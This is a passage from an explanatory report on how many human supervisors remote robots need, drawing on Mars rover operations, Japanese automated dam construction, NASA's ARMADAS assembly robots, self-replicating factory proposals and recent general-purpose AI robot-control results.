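With a 24-hour response, the same calculation gives 143 robots, but most of them would be standing still. The number working at any moment is 42 in both cases, because it depends only on how long a robot works between requests and how much attention each request takes. Slower answers therefore increase the number of robots needed for a given amount of work, from 43 to 143 in this example, but not the number of supervisors. Less frequent requests would reduce the number of both.

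Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in February 2026. If the assistants were busy 70 per cent of the time, each car would take up about a minute of their time per hour. Waymo can also send people to fetch a stranded car at extra cost, which isn't possible on Mars.

### Why supervisors need spare time

Robots don't space out their requests evenly, so a queue can form even when the supervisor has time to spare. Suppose requests arrive at random, and most take less than ten minutes to answer but a few take much longer. For one supervisor working alone, standard queueing theory gives these average waits before the supervisor even looks at a request:

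| Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 70% | 23 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |

A supervisor who is busy 70 per cent of the time can't keep to a 15-minute response, because a robot waits 23 minutes on average for attention and another ten for the answer. These delays reduce the robot's working time from 98 to about 95 per cent. Four supervisors sharing one queue from about 170 robots would be just as busy, but the average wait would drop below four minutes because all four would rarely be occupied with long requests at once.

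Sharing supervisors helps less when one event causes many requests, as in the San Francisco power cut. The monthly average wait can look fine even if every robot on the site stood still for an afternoon, so a project should base its staffing on the worst hour it can tolerate.

### Curiosity's lost days

In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues at JPL (2016) measured how much time the Curiosity rover lost in 2014 and 2015. They studied three of its science campaigns sol by sol, using the rover's plans, data and operations reports. They also interviewed five scientists, three people who plan the rover's drives and five who lead planning shifts.

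The interviewees named "restricted sols" as a major problem when the rover was driving. The operations team works during the day on Earth, and sols (Martian days) are longer than Earth days, so the two schedules drift in and out of step. At times the rover's end-of-day data arrives too late for the team to study it and write new commands before Curiosity starts its next sol. Curiosity then spends that sol on a limited set of activities. It can't drive far, because the commands the team is writing would be for a place it had left.

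Gaines, Doran and colleagues, in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, report that 41 per cent of the mission's sols were restricted. They sorted the sols of the three campaigns as follows:

| What happened on the sol | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant progress on the campaign's goals | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| An extra drive that nobody had expected to need | 2 | 6 | 5 |
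| Little progress after a drive, because people had not yet seen the new location | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Work put off to deal with an unexpected issue | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Very little activity, because the team had no time to plan more | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** | **24** | **24** |

Curiosity made no significant progress on almost half of the 67 sols in the three campaigns: 11 of 19 in the first, 11 of 24 in the second and 10 of 24 in the third. The rover often did other science or maintenance on the sols without significant progress.

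Seventeen of the 32 unproductive sols went on extra drives and unexpected issues, the kind of trouble that stop-and-ask is for. The other 15 were unproductive even though nothing had gone wrong, either because the rover had reached a new place and people had to see it before they could choose what to do there, or because they hadn't had time to write enough commands. A robot that never got into trouble would still lose time this way if it needed new instructions after every move. For the pad builder, T should therefore include routine questions such as "which strip next?" as well as calls for help.

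Gaines and colleagues estimate that the rover had enough energy and waking time for another 72, 62 and 69 hours of work in the three campaigns, or about three hours per sol. Human planning time was often the tighter limit. When one planning shift had to cover three sols instead of one, the rover's computer was in use for 15 per cent less time per sol. Planners also allowed extra time in case activities ran late, and the rover usually sat idle when that time wasn't needed.

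These figures probably don't carry over directly to construction, because the researchers chose campaigns dominated by driving and taking pictures. They left out those devoted to collecting samples, where the rover does more work in contact with rock. The share of productive sols also doesn't fully measure how well a campaign went. The team generally found Pahrump Hills the most satisfying of the three campaigns, although it had the lowest share. It had a good long-term plan, and the rover surveyed the whole area before people chose where to look more closely, so good planning may matter more than keeping the robot busy.

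### A rover that plans its own week

The JPL group then designed a rover that would need people less often. Gaines, Russino and colleagues report in *Self-Reliant Rover Design for Increasing Mission Productivity* that Curiosity has over 1,000 separate fault monitors. The problems that halt a drive are usually harmless, so the new design includes a simplified physical model of the rover that helps the software trace a fault to its cause. According to JPL, the rover could then decide whether to resume the drive with new expectations.

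People would still direct the rover, but by giving it goals instead of a timetable. For example, scientists could award a plan 10 points for three pictures of layered rock and 2 points for each extra picture, up to five pictures in all. Russino, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *Pathogen*, describe how the planning software uses such scores:

1. It starts with an empty plan and tries adding each possible next activity.
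2. It scores every partial plan by the goals already met and those it could still meet.
3. It discards plans that break a limit, such as minimum battery charge, or can no longer beat the best one found.
4. It keeps extending the promising plans until time runs out, then uses the best.
5. If a drive takes much longer than expected or a new goal arrives, it plans again.

In one test with ten places to visit, the software had a plan for visiting six of them after 10 seconds. After 30 seconds it had a plan for visiting all ten in seven sols, and after two minutes it had reduced that to five sols.

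The group tested the whole system in 2018 with a research rover in JPL's Mars Yard, an outdoor test area. Three planetary scientists from the Curiosity mission set the goals in three sessions, and the rover worked alone between them. The simulated contact schedule followed the passes of a real Mars orbiter.

| | Curiosity-style rover (estimated) | Self-reliant rover |
|---|---|---|
| Sols to survey all the chosen locations | 28 | 6 |
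| Locations surveyed in one week | 3 | 11 |

Russino and colleagues report this as an 80 per cent cut in mission time and a 267 per cent increase in locations surveyed. The scientists would sometimes have chosen different observations from those the rover chose, but judged it had surveyed every location well enough.

The size of the gain depends on an estimate of what a Curiosity-style rover would have done, since nobody ran that comparison. The researchers assumed that the rover could survey at most one location per exchange with Earth and would need more exchanges to get around sand. These assumptions are reasonable for Curiosity, but they leave little room for a clever human planner to save time. The yard was also much smaller than a real site, so the team multiplied its distances by eight and scaled the time to match.

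A more serious limitation for stop-and-ask is that the software was a prototype with known bugs. When it ran into a problem, the team could restart it from a saved point, and the results combine several such runs. On Mars, some of those problems might have meant waiting for help, which would have reduced the gain. The planner also had no good way to detect an impossible goal, such as a target in the middle of a sand pit, so it could keep rescheduling an activity that was bound to fail.

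Even if the real saving were half as large, it would be impressive for software that only chooses and orders familiar activities. This suggests that a robot doesn't need human-level reasoning to avoid asking people many routine questions, as long as they can express what they want as goals. JPL says the work has ended and that the scientists thought the approach suited surveys and long drives. Plans for building a pad should be easier to score than plans for geology because the goals are clearer, but the steps of building a pad depend on one another much more.

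### Sixty engineers for one rover

The estimate of 43 robots per person is far from current practice on Mars. Perseverance's robotic operations team, which handles driving, the arm and sampling, has had up to 60 engineers, and the rover also needs scientists and other engineers. Besides answering requests, the team plans each sol, watches for wear, maintains its tools and tests new software.

A team like this is vulnerable to events on Earth. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 members left between September 2024 and December 2025, which they put at 53.2 per cent of the team's size. Some took other jobs, while others left because of layoffs, budget cuts or a change in the rules on working from home. Because of budget cuts, the project replaced only 40 per cent of those who left. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL stopped the rover's operations for twelve days.

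NASA's *2026 Planetary Mission Senior Review* (2026) gives a rare view of what happens when a robot keeps its abilities but loses supervisors. The Perseverance team proposed a different two-year route for each of three budgets, and an outside panel rated them:

| Budget | Distance | Shifts for planning targeted science | Panel's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 13.3 km | 61 | Excellent |
| Middle | 11.2 km | 33 | Excellent/Very Good |
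| Low | 12.0 km | 12 | Good |

The rover would drive nearly as far on the low budget as on the high one, because AutoNav can do most of the driving with little help. But people would choose what to examine only about once per kilometre on the low budget, compared with once every 220 metres on the high one. Autonomy replaces supervisors well for the task it was built for, but hardly at all for other tasks. Similarly, a pad-building robot could keep levelling open ground with very few staff while its difficult jobs went undone.

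The panel also warned that funding below the middle level would significantly increase the risk of mission-ending human errors and remove experts who are important for understanding faults. The low budget would remove all seven of the mission's lead engineers for operations, several deputies and an engineer from each of four operations teams. A stop-and-ask robot depends on experts like these, who may seem underemployed for months before a fault occurs.

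NASA currently faces this question. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) reports that the White House proposed in April to halve Perseverance's operating funds. According to the Miami Herald, some of the money would go to other planetary missions. A few months earlier, Congress had rejected a very similar budget for NASA as a whole.

Remote supervision can be cheaper when there are many similar machines, as in mining. Controllers in Perth supervise driverless trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, about 1,500 kilometres away. The company has reported that each driverless truck worked about 700 hours a year more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost about 15 per cent less. The trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes. They also follow mapped roads on a private site, and a mechanic can drive out to one that breaks down. The Japanese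 contractor Kajima likewise has small teams supervise groups of automated construction machines.

### When autonomy pays for itself

An idle robot can cost far more than the people who supervise it. The Planetary Society's *The Cost of Perseverance, in Context* puts the cost of developing the rover and operating it for roughly its first two years at $2.7 billion. By late 2026 Perseverance had been on Mars for about 2,100 days, which works out to about $1.3 million per day. Even at $1,500 each per day, the 60 engineers would cost only $90,000 a day. The $2.7 billion is already spent, and the daily figure keeps falling as the rover ages, but the comparison explains why NASA would assign so many people to one rover.

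For a fleet of cheaper robots, whether more autonomy is worth developing depends on how many of them can use the same software. Suppose a new ability takes 100 person-years to develop and test, then saves one person-year of supervision per robot each year. Recovering that effort would take a century with one robot, but two years with 50. Staff savings alone will therefore rarely justify much autonomy for a single lunar or Martian robot. The stronger reason is the extra work the robot gets done, especially where it would otherwise wait a day for an answer.

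A project could also send more robots and let them wait. Three Martian robots that each work 29 per cent of the time do slightly more than one that works 81 per cent of the time. This makes sense if the robots are cheap to build and launch and can work on separate strips of ground. Extra robots help less when each step depends on the one before, because all three will then wait for the same answer.

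Testing is a large part of the work of making a robot autonomous, and it needs some of the same people and equipment as running the robot. The group that adapted AutoNav to rougher ground started work in April 2024. Perseverance began using an update that included the group's changes in August 2025, but Maimone and colleagues explain that many of the new features could not be switched on yet. Engineers had taken wheel motors from the rover's duplicate on Earth to test how long such motors last, so the duplicate couldn't drive. It returned to testing in March 2025 with its middle wheels rolling freely. The project eventually decided to install the software on time and keep any untested features off where possible.

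Some of that testing was still unfinished at the end of the year because the team was short of staff. So a project that cuts its supervisors too early may delay the software meant to replace them. It would be safer to wait until the robot makes fewer requests.

### Would astronauts be faster?

Astronauts can identify a rock without waiting for an answer from Earth. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford argued in *Dispelling the Myth of Robotic Efficiency* (2012) that this makes them far more productive than robots. In 1972, two Apollo 17 astronauts drove nearly 36 kilometres on the Moon in three days, while the Opportunity rover took about eight years to cover almost the same distance on Mars. Crawford also cites Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for Spirit and Opportunity, who wrote that a person could do in less than a minute most of what a rover does on a perfect day.

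Waiting explains only part of the difference. Apollo 17's crew were on the Moon for 75 hours and spent about 22 of them, or 29 per cent, outside the lander. A robot on Mars that works for ten hours and then waits a day for an answer is working for the same share of its time. The astronauts got so much done because they worked quickly once outside. They drove at about 8 kilometres an hour, whereas Perseverance has averaged about 90 metres an hour while driving.

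Better autonomy can raise a robot's productivity only so far by removing waits. A robot that works 29 per cent of the time would become at most 3.4 times as productive if it never waited. To match a person, it would also need to move faster and have better hands.

Rovers could do more than they do now. Maimone and colleagues give figures that add up to about 467 hours of driving over Perseverance's first 1,710 sols, an average of 16 minutes per sol. The rover covered 42 kilometres in that time, which it could have done in less than three weeks by driving without a break. It spent the rest of the time on science, sampling, charging, maintenance and waiting. Its longest drive in one sol, in June 2025, was 411.7 metres, nearly all of it autonomous. If it drove that far every sol, it would match Apollo 17's distance in 87 sols.

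The main reply to Crawford is about money. Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees argue in *The End of Astronauts* (2022) that robots keep getting better, while people will always need air, food, radiation protection and a way home. Crawford accepts that astronauts cost much more but thinks comparing whole missions is misleading. He estimates that Apollo cost about a dozen times as much per landing site as Curiosity, but that each Apollo crew achieved vastly more at its site.

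That argument is strongest for geology, where a trained person with a hammer can answer a question in seconds. It is weaker for levelling soil, which is slow, repetitive work that a machine would have to do anyway. An astronaut nearby would still be very useful when the pad builder hit a stone, and a crew already on the Moon for other reasons could help at little extra cost. But they couldn't help with the first pad if it had to be ready before they landed.

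## Can building sites be designed so that simpler robots are enough?

Planners can also reduce the need for help by changing the site instead of the robot. Before the pad builder starts work, a survey machine could look for buried boulders. Planners could then move the pad or send a digger to clear the ground. The pad builder would rarely encounter a boulder, so it wouldn't need to be better at dealing with them.

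This kind of preparation does little for a rover exploring Mars, which keeps moving to ground that nobody has seen up close. A building robot repeats the same few jobs on the same patch for months, so it benefits from the preparation many times over. MLIT's *ダム現場の働き方改革事例集*, a casebook from Japan's infrastructure ministry, explains that large dams suit trials of new methods for similar reasons: much of the work repeats, and the building yards are large.

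Construction is harder than exploration in other ways. If a rover parks 20 centimetres from its planned spot, it can start its next drive from there. In a building, each part's position depends on the one before it, so errors add up. If a robot lays 100 blocks in a row, each 1 millimetre too far from the last, the final block ends up about 10 centimetres out of place. If the errors fall randomly in both directions, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is √100 × 1 millimetre, or 1 centimetre. That is still too much if the last block has to line up with a bolt hole.

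Parts also have to fit together, and lining them up is the kind of precise work that signal delay slows most. Engineers can make it easier by designing the parts and the site around the robot:

| Change to the site or the parts | What the robot no longer has to work out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and clear the ground first | Whether a stone is loose | The survey misses a boulder |
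| Set up beacons or markers | Where it is on smooth ground | Dust covers a marker, or a beacon fails |
| Use identical parts | How to grip and place each one | A part arrives damaged |
| Shape the parts so that they slide into line | How to align them exactly | The robot misses the guide |
| Build machines from replaceable units | What broke inside a unit | The unit jams in its slot |

Several Japanese projects are developing these aids for the Moon. MLIT's *Stardust Program* describes a robot for mapping the ground beneath the lunar surface, with tools including a soil tester and a seismic instrument. The construction company Taisei is combining laser mapping with artificial landmarks so that vehicles can navigate where there are few natural features.

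*What Role Could Robots Play in Lunar Construction?* (Singh, 2026) describes a study from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center that applies the same ideas to a landing pad. The plan uses three rovers, four platforms carrying robotic arms, and a navigation beacon at each corner of the site. A rover scans the area to choose the best location, and the robots clear rocks and level the surface. The platforms then spread and compact soil and fuse it with lasers into hexagonal tiles about 60 centimetres across. Small tiles should make it easier to stop safely, because a robot that develops a problem would have little work left before reaching the edge of a tile.

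### A shelter made of identical blocks

Robots in NASA's ARMADAS project can do very little away from the structure they are building. Construction Dive quotes Christine Gregg, an engineer on the project, as saying that dependable autonomous robots are generally very hard to develop for places as disorderly as a typical construction site. Her team therefore made the structure itself orderly.

Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues, in *Ultra-light, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials*, describe building blocks made of reinforced plastic, each an open frame about 30 centimetres across. One robot carries a block over the outside of the structure, a second puts it in place, and a third crawls through the inside and fastens it. The robots have no cameras or outside positioning system. Each keeps track of its position by counting its steps, since every step takes it from one block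 to another.

Guides on the blocks and the robots correct the placement in stages:

1. The second robot puts the block within 1.78 centimetres and 3 degrees of its ideal position.
2. The fastening robot pushes into the block, and skis on its body slide the block sideways until it is less than a tenth of a millimetre out of line.
3. Claws on the robot grip both blocks and pull them together.
4. The robot turns the fasteners, which press matching features on the two blocks against each other.

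Each stage only has to be accurate enough for the next one to take over. The blocks set the final position, so a robot's placement error doesn't carry over to the next block the way it did in the row of 100.

In a laboratory test, the three robots assembled 256 blocks into a shelter about the size of a shed in 100.4 hours, not counting pauses. NASA spread the work over several weeks of normal working hours so that the team could watch. People wrote the build plan, loaded each block onto the first robot by hand, changed the fastening robot's batteries, and sometimes replaced that robot with a spare while they serviced it.

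They also had to deal with faults. The figures below leave out communication failures and tangled power cables, which the team doesn't expect in a working system:

| Task | Operations | Mechanical faults | Faults that needed hands-on help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying blocks | 14,185 | 218 | 118 |
| Placing blocks | 478 | 10 | 7 |
| Moving inside the structure | 711 | 46 | 30 |
| Fastening faces together | 596 | 33 | 7 |
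| **Total** | **15,970** | **307** | **162** |

The robots completed about 98 per cent of operations without a mechanical fault, but they performed so many that a fault still occurred about every 20 minutes. On Mars, with one exchange of messages a day, 307 requests for help would stretch a 100-hour job to about ten months.

Very few of these faults seem to have needed much thought. In many cases, the operator told the robot to try again, which a robot could do without asking. Many of the others came from a worn drive belt that slipped or a support strut that cracked, and someone had to fix the robot by hand. Human-level reasoning on board would not have helped with those, because the robots could not repair each other. Gregg and colleagues say they have since corrected both the belt and the strut.

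Guides and identical blocks removed most of the need for vision and judgment during assembly, but a lot of maintenance was still needed. The method is ideal for a telescope support or a tower, because the blocks form a stiff, extremely light frame. A landing pad needs something heavier, although a NASA slide suggests that such frames could reinforce concrete made from local soil.

### A dam run like a factory

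The Japanese contractor Kajima has standardised the work of building dams rather than the materials, because soil and gravel can't be replaced with identical blocks. Its system, A4CSEL, controls ordinary bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, explains that Kajima adds satellite positioning, gyroscopes, laser scanners and a computer to each machine. The machine stops if it detects a person or an obstacle and can then restart by itself.

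Kajima has used the system on a large scale since 2020 at Naruse Dam in northern Japan. Trucks bring a mixture of cement, sand and gravel, bulldozers spread it in layers, and rollers compact it. In Izushi and Hamamoto (2024), *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション*, two Kajima engineers describe how they broke this work down into single movements and rebuilt it as a repeating routine. Scheduling software adapted from factories then takes about ten minutes to arrange about 1,500 tasks for some 30 machines over a 12-hour period. The machines correct small deviations themselves, such as uneven ground or a load in slightly the wrong place.

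The engineers also changed the work to suit machines. The trucks reverse for up to 600 metres to reach the bulldozers, so they don't need to turn round on the way. Human drivers would find reversing that far very difficult. Where routes cross, the software lets only one truck through at a time, so the trucks never have to predict what another driver will do.

From 2023, three operators working in shifts ran 14 machines at the dam, or nearly five each, from a control room in Odawara, more than 400 kilometres away. Kajima needed no more operators than it would have needed on site. Kajima's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an entry for an industry award, reports that one person ran up to seven automatic dump trucks over a total of three and a half months. The usual method would have needed 11 people.

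People who didn't develop the system can also use it. After a short training course, an employee of another construction firm managed an automatic bulldozer, an automatic roller and four trucks with human drivers on a project near Sendai.

Izushi and Hamamoto report no accidents at Naruse up to July 2024. In May 2023, the project placed 281,000 cubic metres of material, a national record for one month. Izushi and Hamamoto don't say how often operators had to step in, so we can't tell from the staffing figures how independent the machines were.

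Trimming the slopes at the edge of the dam was too irregular for the routine, so people in Odawara did it with remote-controlled excavators. Japan's space agency, JAXA, divided work the same way in a study with Kajima and several universities from 2016 to 2019. The team redesigned the main tasks of setting up a lunar base as combinations of routine movements that machines would carry out automatically, and left the fine adjustments to remote operators.

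A later test simulated work in the permanently dark craters near the Moon's poles. According to decn.co.jp's *Japanese Construction Company Kajima and JAXA Successfully Demonstrate Remote-Controlled Lunar Construction Machinery* (2023), the test linked machinery in Odawara to a JAXA campus elsewhere in the same prefecture. The title of JAXA's *Demonstration Test of Autonomous Remote Construction Assuming Lunar Environment* (2023) describes the necessary technologies as confirmed, but only for "specific areas on the Moon".

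MLIT lists the lunar project as research and development. The plan is to test the system on Earth, build a simulation platform and simulate lunar construction before building on the Moon. The project assumes more than 100 machines working at once, with long signal delays and no satellite positioning. At the ratio Kajima achieved at the Naruse dam, 100 machines would need about 21 operators. The lunar machines would also have to work without a mechanic, whereas mechanics can reach the dam by road.

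Kajima is still extending the system on Earth. AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (September 2026) reported that the company was testing autonomous heavy machines in Singapore with JTC, a government developer of industrial land.

### Repairs designed in before launch

Designers can also make a machine easier to maintain by deciding before launch how a robot will take it apart. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* describes such a plan for an orbital data centre with about 200 replaceable computer cartridges per megawatt of computing power. Nobody has built one, and the paper's figures are design targets rather than measurements.

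Each megawatt would need roughly 400 standard maintenance operations a year. Most of them are planned upgrades, and only about 70 replace something that has failed or worn out. The plan divides the work according to how predictable it is:

| Work | Who or what does it | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping computer cartridges and storage units | An automatic changer or a remotely steered robot | A visiting service spacecraft |
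| Replacing pumps, valves and batteries | A dexterous robot that people steer | A larger visiting spacecraft or a short crew visit |
| Freeing a stuck connector or tracing an unknown leak | Several robots with special tools | A short visit by astronauts |

Once people have approved the plan for a routine replacement, robots should carry it out alone. For new kinds of mechanical repair, people should steer the robots while onboard software prevents collisions and limits force. The paper describes fully autonomous structural repair as speculative, because engineers can't yet certify how a robot would judge an irregular break or choose a tool for it. It advises using autonomy where shapes are designed and repeatable, instead of "expecting general artificial intelligence to compensate for poor maintainability".

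The features that make the equipment here easy to maintain are quite ordinary. A robot takes hold of a cartridge before it releases any connection, so nothing can drift away. Every latch has a second way to open in case the first one jams. If a step fails, the cartridge stays held and electrically safe, so the robot can stop there and wait. The extra hardware that makes simpler robots sufficient adds roughly a tenth to the mass of the working equipment.

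Spare capacity greatly reduces the losses from waiting for repairs. If one of the data centre's ten sections fails every five years on average, and a replacement takes 180 days to arrive from Earth, the centre loses about 1 per cent of its capacity over time. With a spare section that can take over within a day, it loses about 0.006 per cent, even if engineers spend months on the repair. Similarly, a second pad builder could keep work going at a lunar site while people worked out what was wrong with the first.

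The number of difficult cases still grows with the size of the system. The next table shows how many operations a year would need outside help after the robots had retried, changed tools and tried another robot:

| Operations completed without outside help | 1 megawatt | 1,000 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 400 |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 40 |

The paper sets 99.9 per cent as the minimum for a first megawatt. The ARMADAS robots were laboratory prototypes and needed hands-on help about six times for every ten blocks.

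Repair robots will also break, so the plan includes tow points that work without power, replaceable joints and cameras, and arms that can reach one another. Such features could have dealt with some of the 162 faults that ARMADAS engineers fixed by hand.

### What lunar builders have so far

Lunar construction companies are still far from having a prepared site with spare parts. *Без этого на Луне не построить базу* (Jin, 2026) reports that two American companies, Interlune and the equipment maker Vermeer, showed a full-size prototype of a lunar excavator in May 2025. They are now developing a rover attachment to clear and level the ground and prepare landing sites, which they plan to test on Earth before launching it in 2028. In November 2026, The Construction Index's *Out of this world* (2026) reported that Vermeer was expanding the partnership.

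The excavator exists as a prototype on Earth, while the site-preparation machine and its autonomy on the Moon are only planned. Tests on Earth can't fully show how a machine will perform on the Moon, partly because it will weigh only a sixth as much there. Its wheels will have less grip for pushing a blade, so a stone it could move on Earth might stop it.

The first machine also has to work on unprepared ground, clearing the first stones and setting up the first beacons. The ARMADAS robots needed similar preparation, and their team had to provide five blocks for them to start from. This stage will probably produce the most unfamiliar problems, but it involves the fewest robots. A project can assign a whole team to supervise one early machine, as NASA does for Perseverance, and then rely on the prepared site when it sends more machines.

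### Factories that copy themselves

The hardest case is a lunar industry that repairs and extends itself. It would have to make its own spare parts and repair its own repair robots, so engineers couldn't prepare the site just once.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a factory that would land as a "seed" of about 100 tonnes and produce its own mass in new equipment in about a year. The design relied heavily on preparing the site. Robots would pave the ground with slabs of melted rock and navigate by a network of radio beacons. The factory would make 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed and import items that are light but hard to make, such as computer chips.

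In the fully autonomous version, unforeseen faults go to the factory's central computer, which has to coordinate repairs and respond to emergencies, so the study assumed somebody would build a computer capable of this. It also considered having people on Earth run or supervise the factory, or having people live there and help it grow.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that a machine can copy itself without artificial intelligence. They estimate that matching a human mind would take 10 to 1,000 trillion operations per second, far more than any industrial manufacturing machine needs. Computer worms copy themselves with a few kilobytes of code, and life on Earth was copying itself billions of years before human intelligence appeared. They conclude that the first self-copying machines will probably carry no AI, and that adding it would make them harder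 to build and more dangerous.

The argument is convincing about copying, which mainly requires following stored instructions, but much weaker about faults. A computer worm can be simple because people maintain the computers it runs on. Bacteria have no such help, but a population can survive losing most of its members, while a project with one 100-tonne factory on the Moon can't survive losing that factory. If a furnace cracks in a way nobody expected, the cause won't be in the instructions for building another one.

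Freitas and Merkle also expected basic self-copying machines to arrive long before AI, but capable general-purpose AI models came first, and nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself. A future design might therefore include AI because it is available, even if copying doesn't require it.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2013) proposes a more gradual route, starting with equipment that can make only some of its own parts. Each generation of equipment would make a larger share of the next. They estimate that this could take as little as 12 tonnes of cargo over about 20 years. People on Earth would steer the first machines and gradually hand over control, until the industry was independent enough to spread to the asteroid belt.

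People on Earth would handle unforeseen faults in the early generations, and the machines would handle more of them in later ones. This is the most plausible of the three approaches, because operators would learn which faults are common before the machines had to handle them alone. But it only postpones the need for onboard reasoning.

The size of the industry may force the change sooner than signal delay does. The smaller version of the plan ends with 60 humanoid robots. If one person could look after 43 robots, as estimated earlier, two supervisors on duty would be enough. A faster version, with 41 tonnes of cargo, ends with as many as 100,000 robots, which would need about 2,300 supervisors on duty at the same ratio.

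If the number of machines doubles every year, the number of requests for help doubles too, unless each machine needs help half as often as the year before. After ten years there are 1,024 times as many machines. To keep the same number of supervisors, a machine that once needed help every ten hours would have to work for about 14 months between requests.

When machines are copies of one design, a fix for one can be applied to all of them, but they also share any design flaws. If a bearing wears out after 9,000 hours in one machine, it will wear out in the others too, including the machines that make new bearings. The factory could then lose the ability to repair itself unless it had spare bearings, a second design, or a supply of bearings from Earth.

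## What do general-purpose AI models add, and what risks do they bring?

Preparing a site removes many surprises, and until now people on Earth have usually dealt with the rest. General-purpose AI models offer an alternative because they can respond to problems nobody programmed them for. Given pictures of the pad builder's stone and a record of the load on the blade, a model might suggest that the stone is the tip of a boulder and propose moving the strip by half a metre.

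### Do remote robots need general intelligence?

People argued about robot autonomy long before general-purpose AI models existed. Korf (1982) made the case for autonomous robots in *Space Robotics*, a survey for the US Defense Department's research agency. Korf argued that steering robots from Earth suffers from signal delay, limited bandwidth, the cost of ground staff and the limits of human attention. Korf cites an estimate that a Mars rover steered entirely from Earth would do useful work 5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a rover with significant autonomy.

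With one exchange a day, a rover that needs help about every hour and a quarter works 5 per cent of the time, and one that needs it every four days works 80 per cent of the time. Curiosity, which has no general intelligence on board, made significant progress on about half of the sols that JPL studied. That falls between Korf's figures of 5 and 80 per cent, though the measures aren't quite the same.

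Korf's argument therefore supports autonomy more than general intelligence. In one of the report's examples of supervised autonomy, taken from a NASA study group, scientists outline reddish material on a picture, and the rover drives over, picks up a sample, avoids a raised flap on one of its instruments and drops the sample into another instrument. Korf also mentions a rover in the path of a landslide. The rover can't wait for instructions, but a reflex to drive away might be enough.

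Staff savings have come more slowly. Korf cites a NASA study that projected automation would cut the cost of supporting missions a hundredfold by 2000. Perseverance's robotic operations team has had up to 60 engineers.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, held that useful robots need much less than human brainpower. Moravec estimated the computing needed to match the retina and scaled it up by weight to about 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, but called the extrapolation risky. A robot with 5 per cent of that could rehearse its actions in a simulation and learn from them. A much weaker one could do almost any simple chore, but would cope only with the contingencies in its programs.

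Moravec found that customers cared more about reliability. They rejected factory robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down stairs, but they tolerated a mistake every six months. Engineers had repeatedly fixed the most common remaining failure until their robots ran for years without a fault, but this worked only on routes arranged in advance.

A Martian robot that needed help every six months and waited a day for it would work more than 99 per cent of the time, though a site with 20 such robots would have a mistake about every nine days. Someone can pull a factory robot out of a corner, but a robot stuck on Mars may be lost. Moravec's argument is strong for repetitive work on prepared ground, but weaker where a rare failure cannot be undone.

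The opposite view is most persuasive for probes to other stars. Centauri Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship* (2019) discusses a paper on such probes by the engineer Andreas Hein and the novelist Stephen Baxter. In the 1970s, the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus, a probe that would fly past Barnard's Star and repair itself on the way. The star is about six light years away, so a probe there would wait about 12 years for an answer from Earth. Hein and Baxter also consider "Philosopher" probes, which would explore without a fixed task, test hypotheses and perhaps build new probes from local materials.

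Even at this distance, the need for intelligence depends on the task. If a fault occurred during the decades of cruising, the probe could wait 12 years for advice as long as it was in a safe state, but it couldn't wait during the flyby, which would be over in days.

| Robot | Wait for an answer | What can't wait | What it needs on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad builder on the Moon, Earth in view | Minutes | Tipping, sliding, material that is setting | Reflexes and planned fallbacks |
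| Rover on Mars | About a day | Sliding, digging into sand | The same, plus software that plans familiar work |
| Probe flying past another star | 12 years | The whole encounter | The same, plus repairs to its own equipment |
| Open-ended probe at another star | 12 years | Nearly everything | General intelligence |

### What the models can do now

General-purpose models have become surprisingly good at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes. The model painted the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, and the results were very good after five attempts.

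Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems, and language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in a year, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. But the robots are still slow, the most capable systems cost the most to run, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

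Three results from November 2026 show how much success depends on the test:

| Model | Robot and task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 with a second Gemini model | Real humanoid sorting metal brackets on car production lines | 96% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid doing ten household and industrial tasks in new scenes | 61% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Real two-armed robots doing 16 varied tasks | 41.2% |

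*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the model used in the factory trial. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid called Apollo 2 took brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order needed on the production line. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's maker, Apptronik, said a few weeks of extra training had improved performance considerably, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

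*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, points out that Google has not disclosed the number or length of the trials. The number matters because a robot that succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts could easily have a true success rate as low as 80 per cent, while one that succeeded in 960 out of 1,000 almost certainly has a rate above 94 per cent.

Even at 96 per cent, a robot would almost never get through the 100-step job described earlier without a failure.

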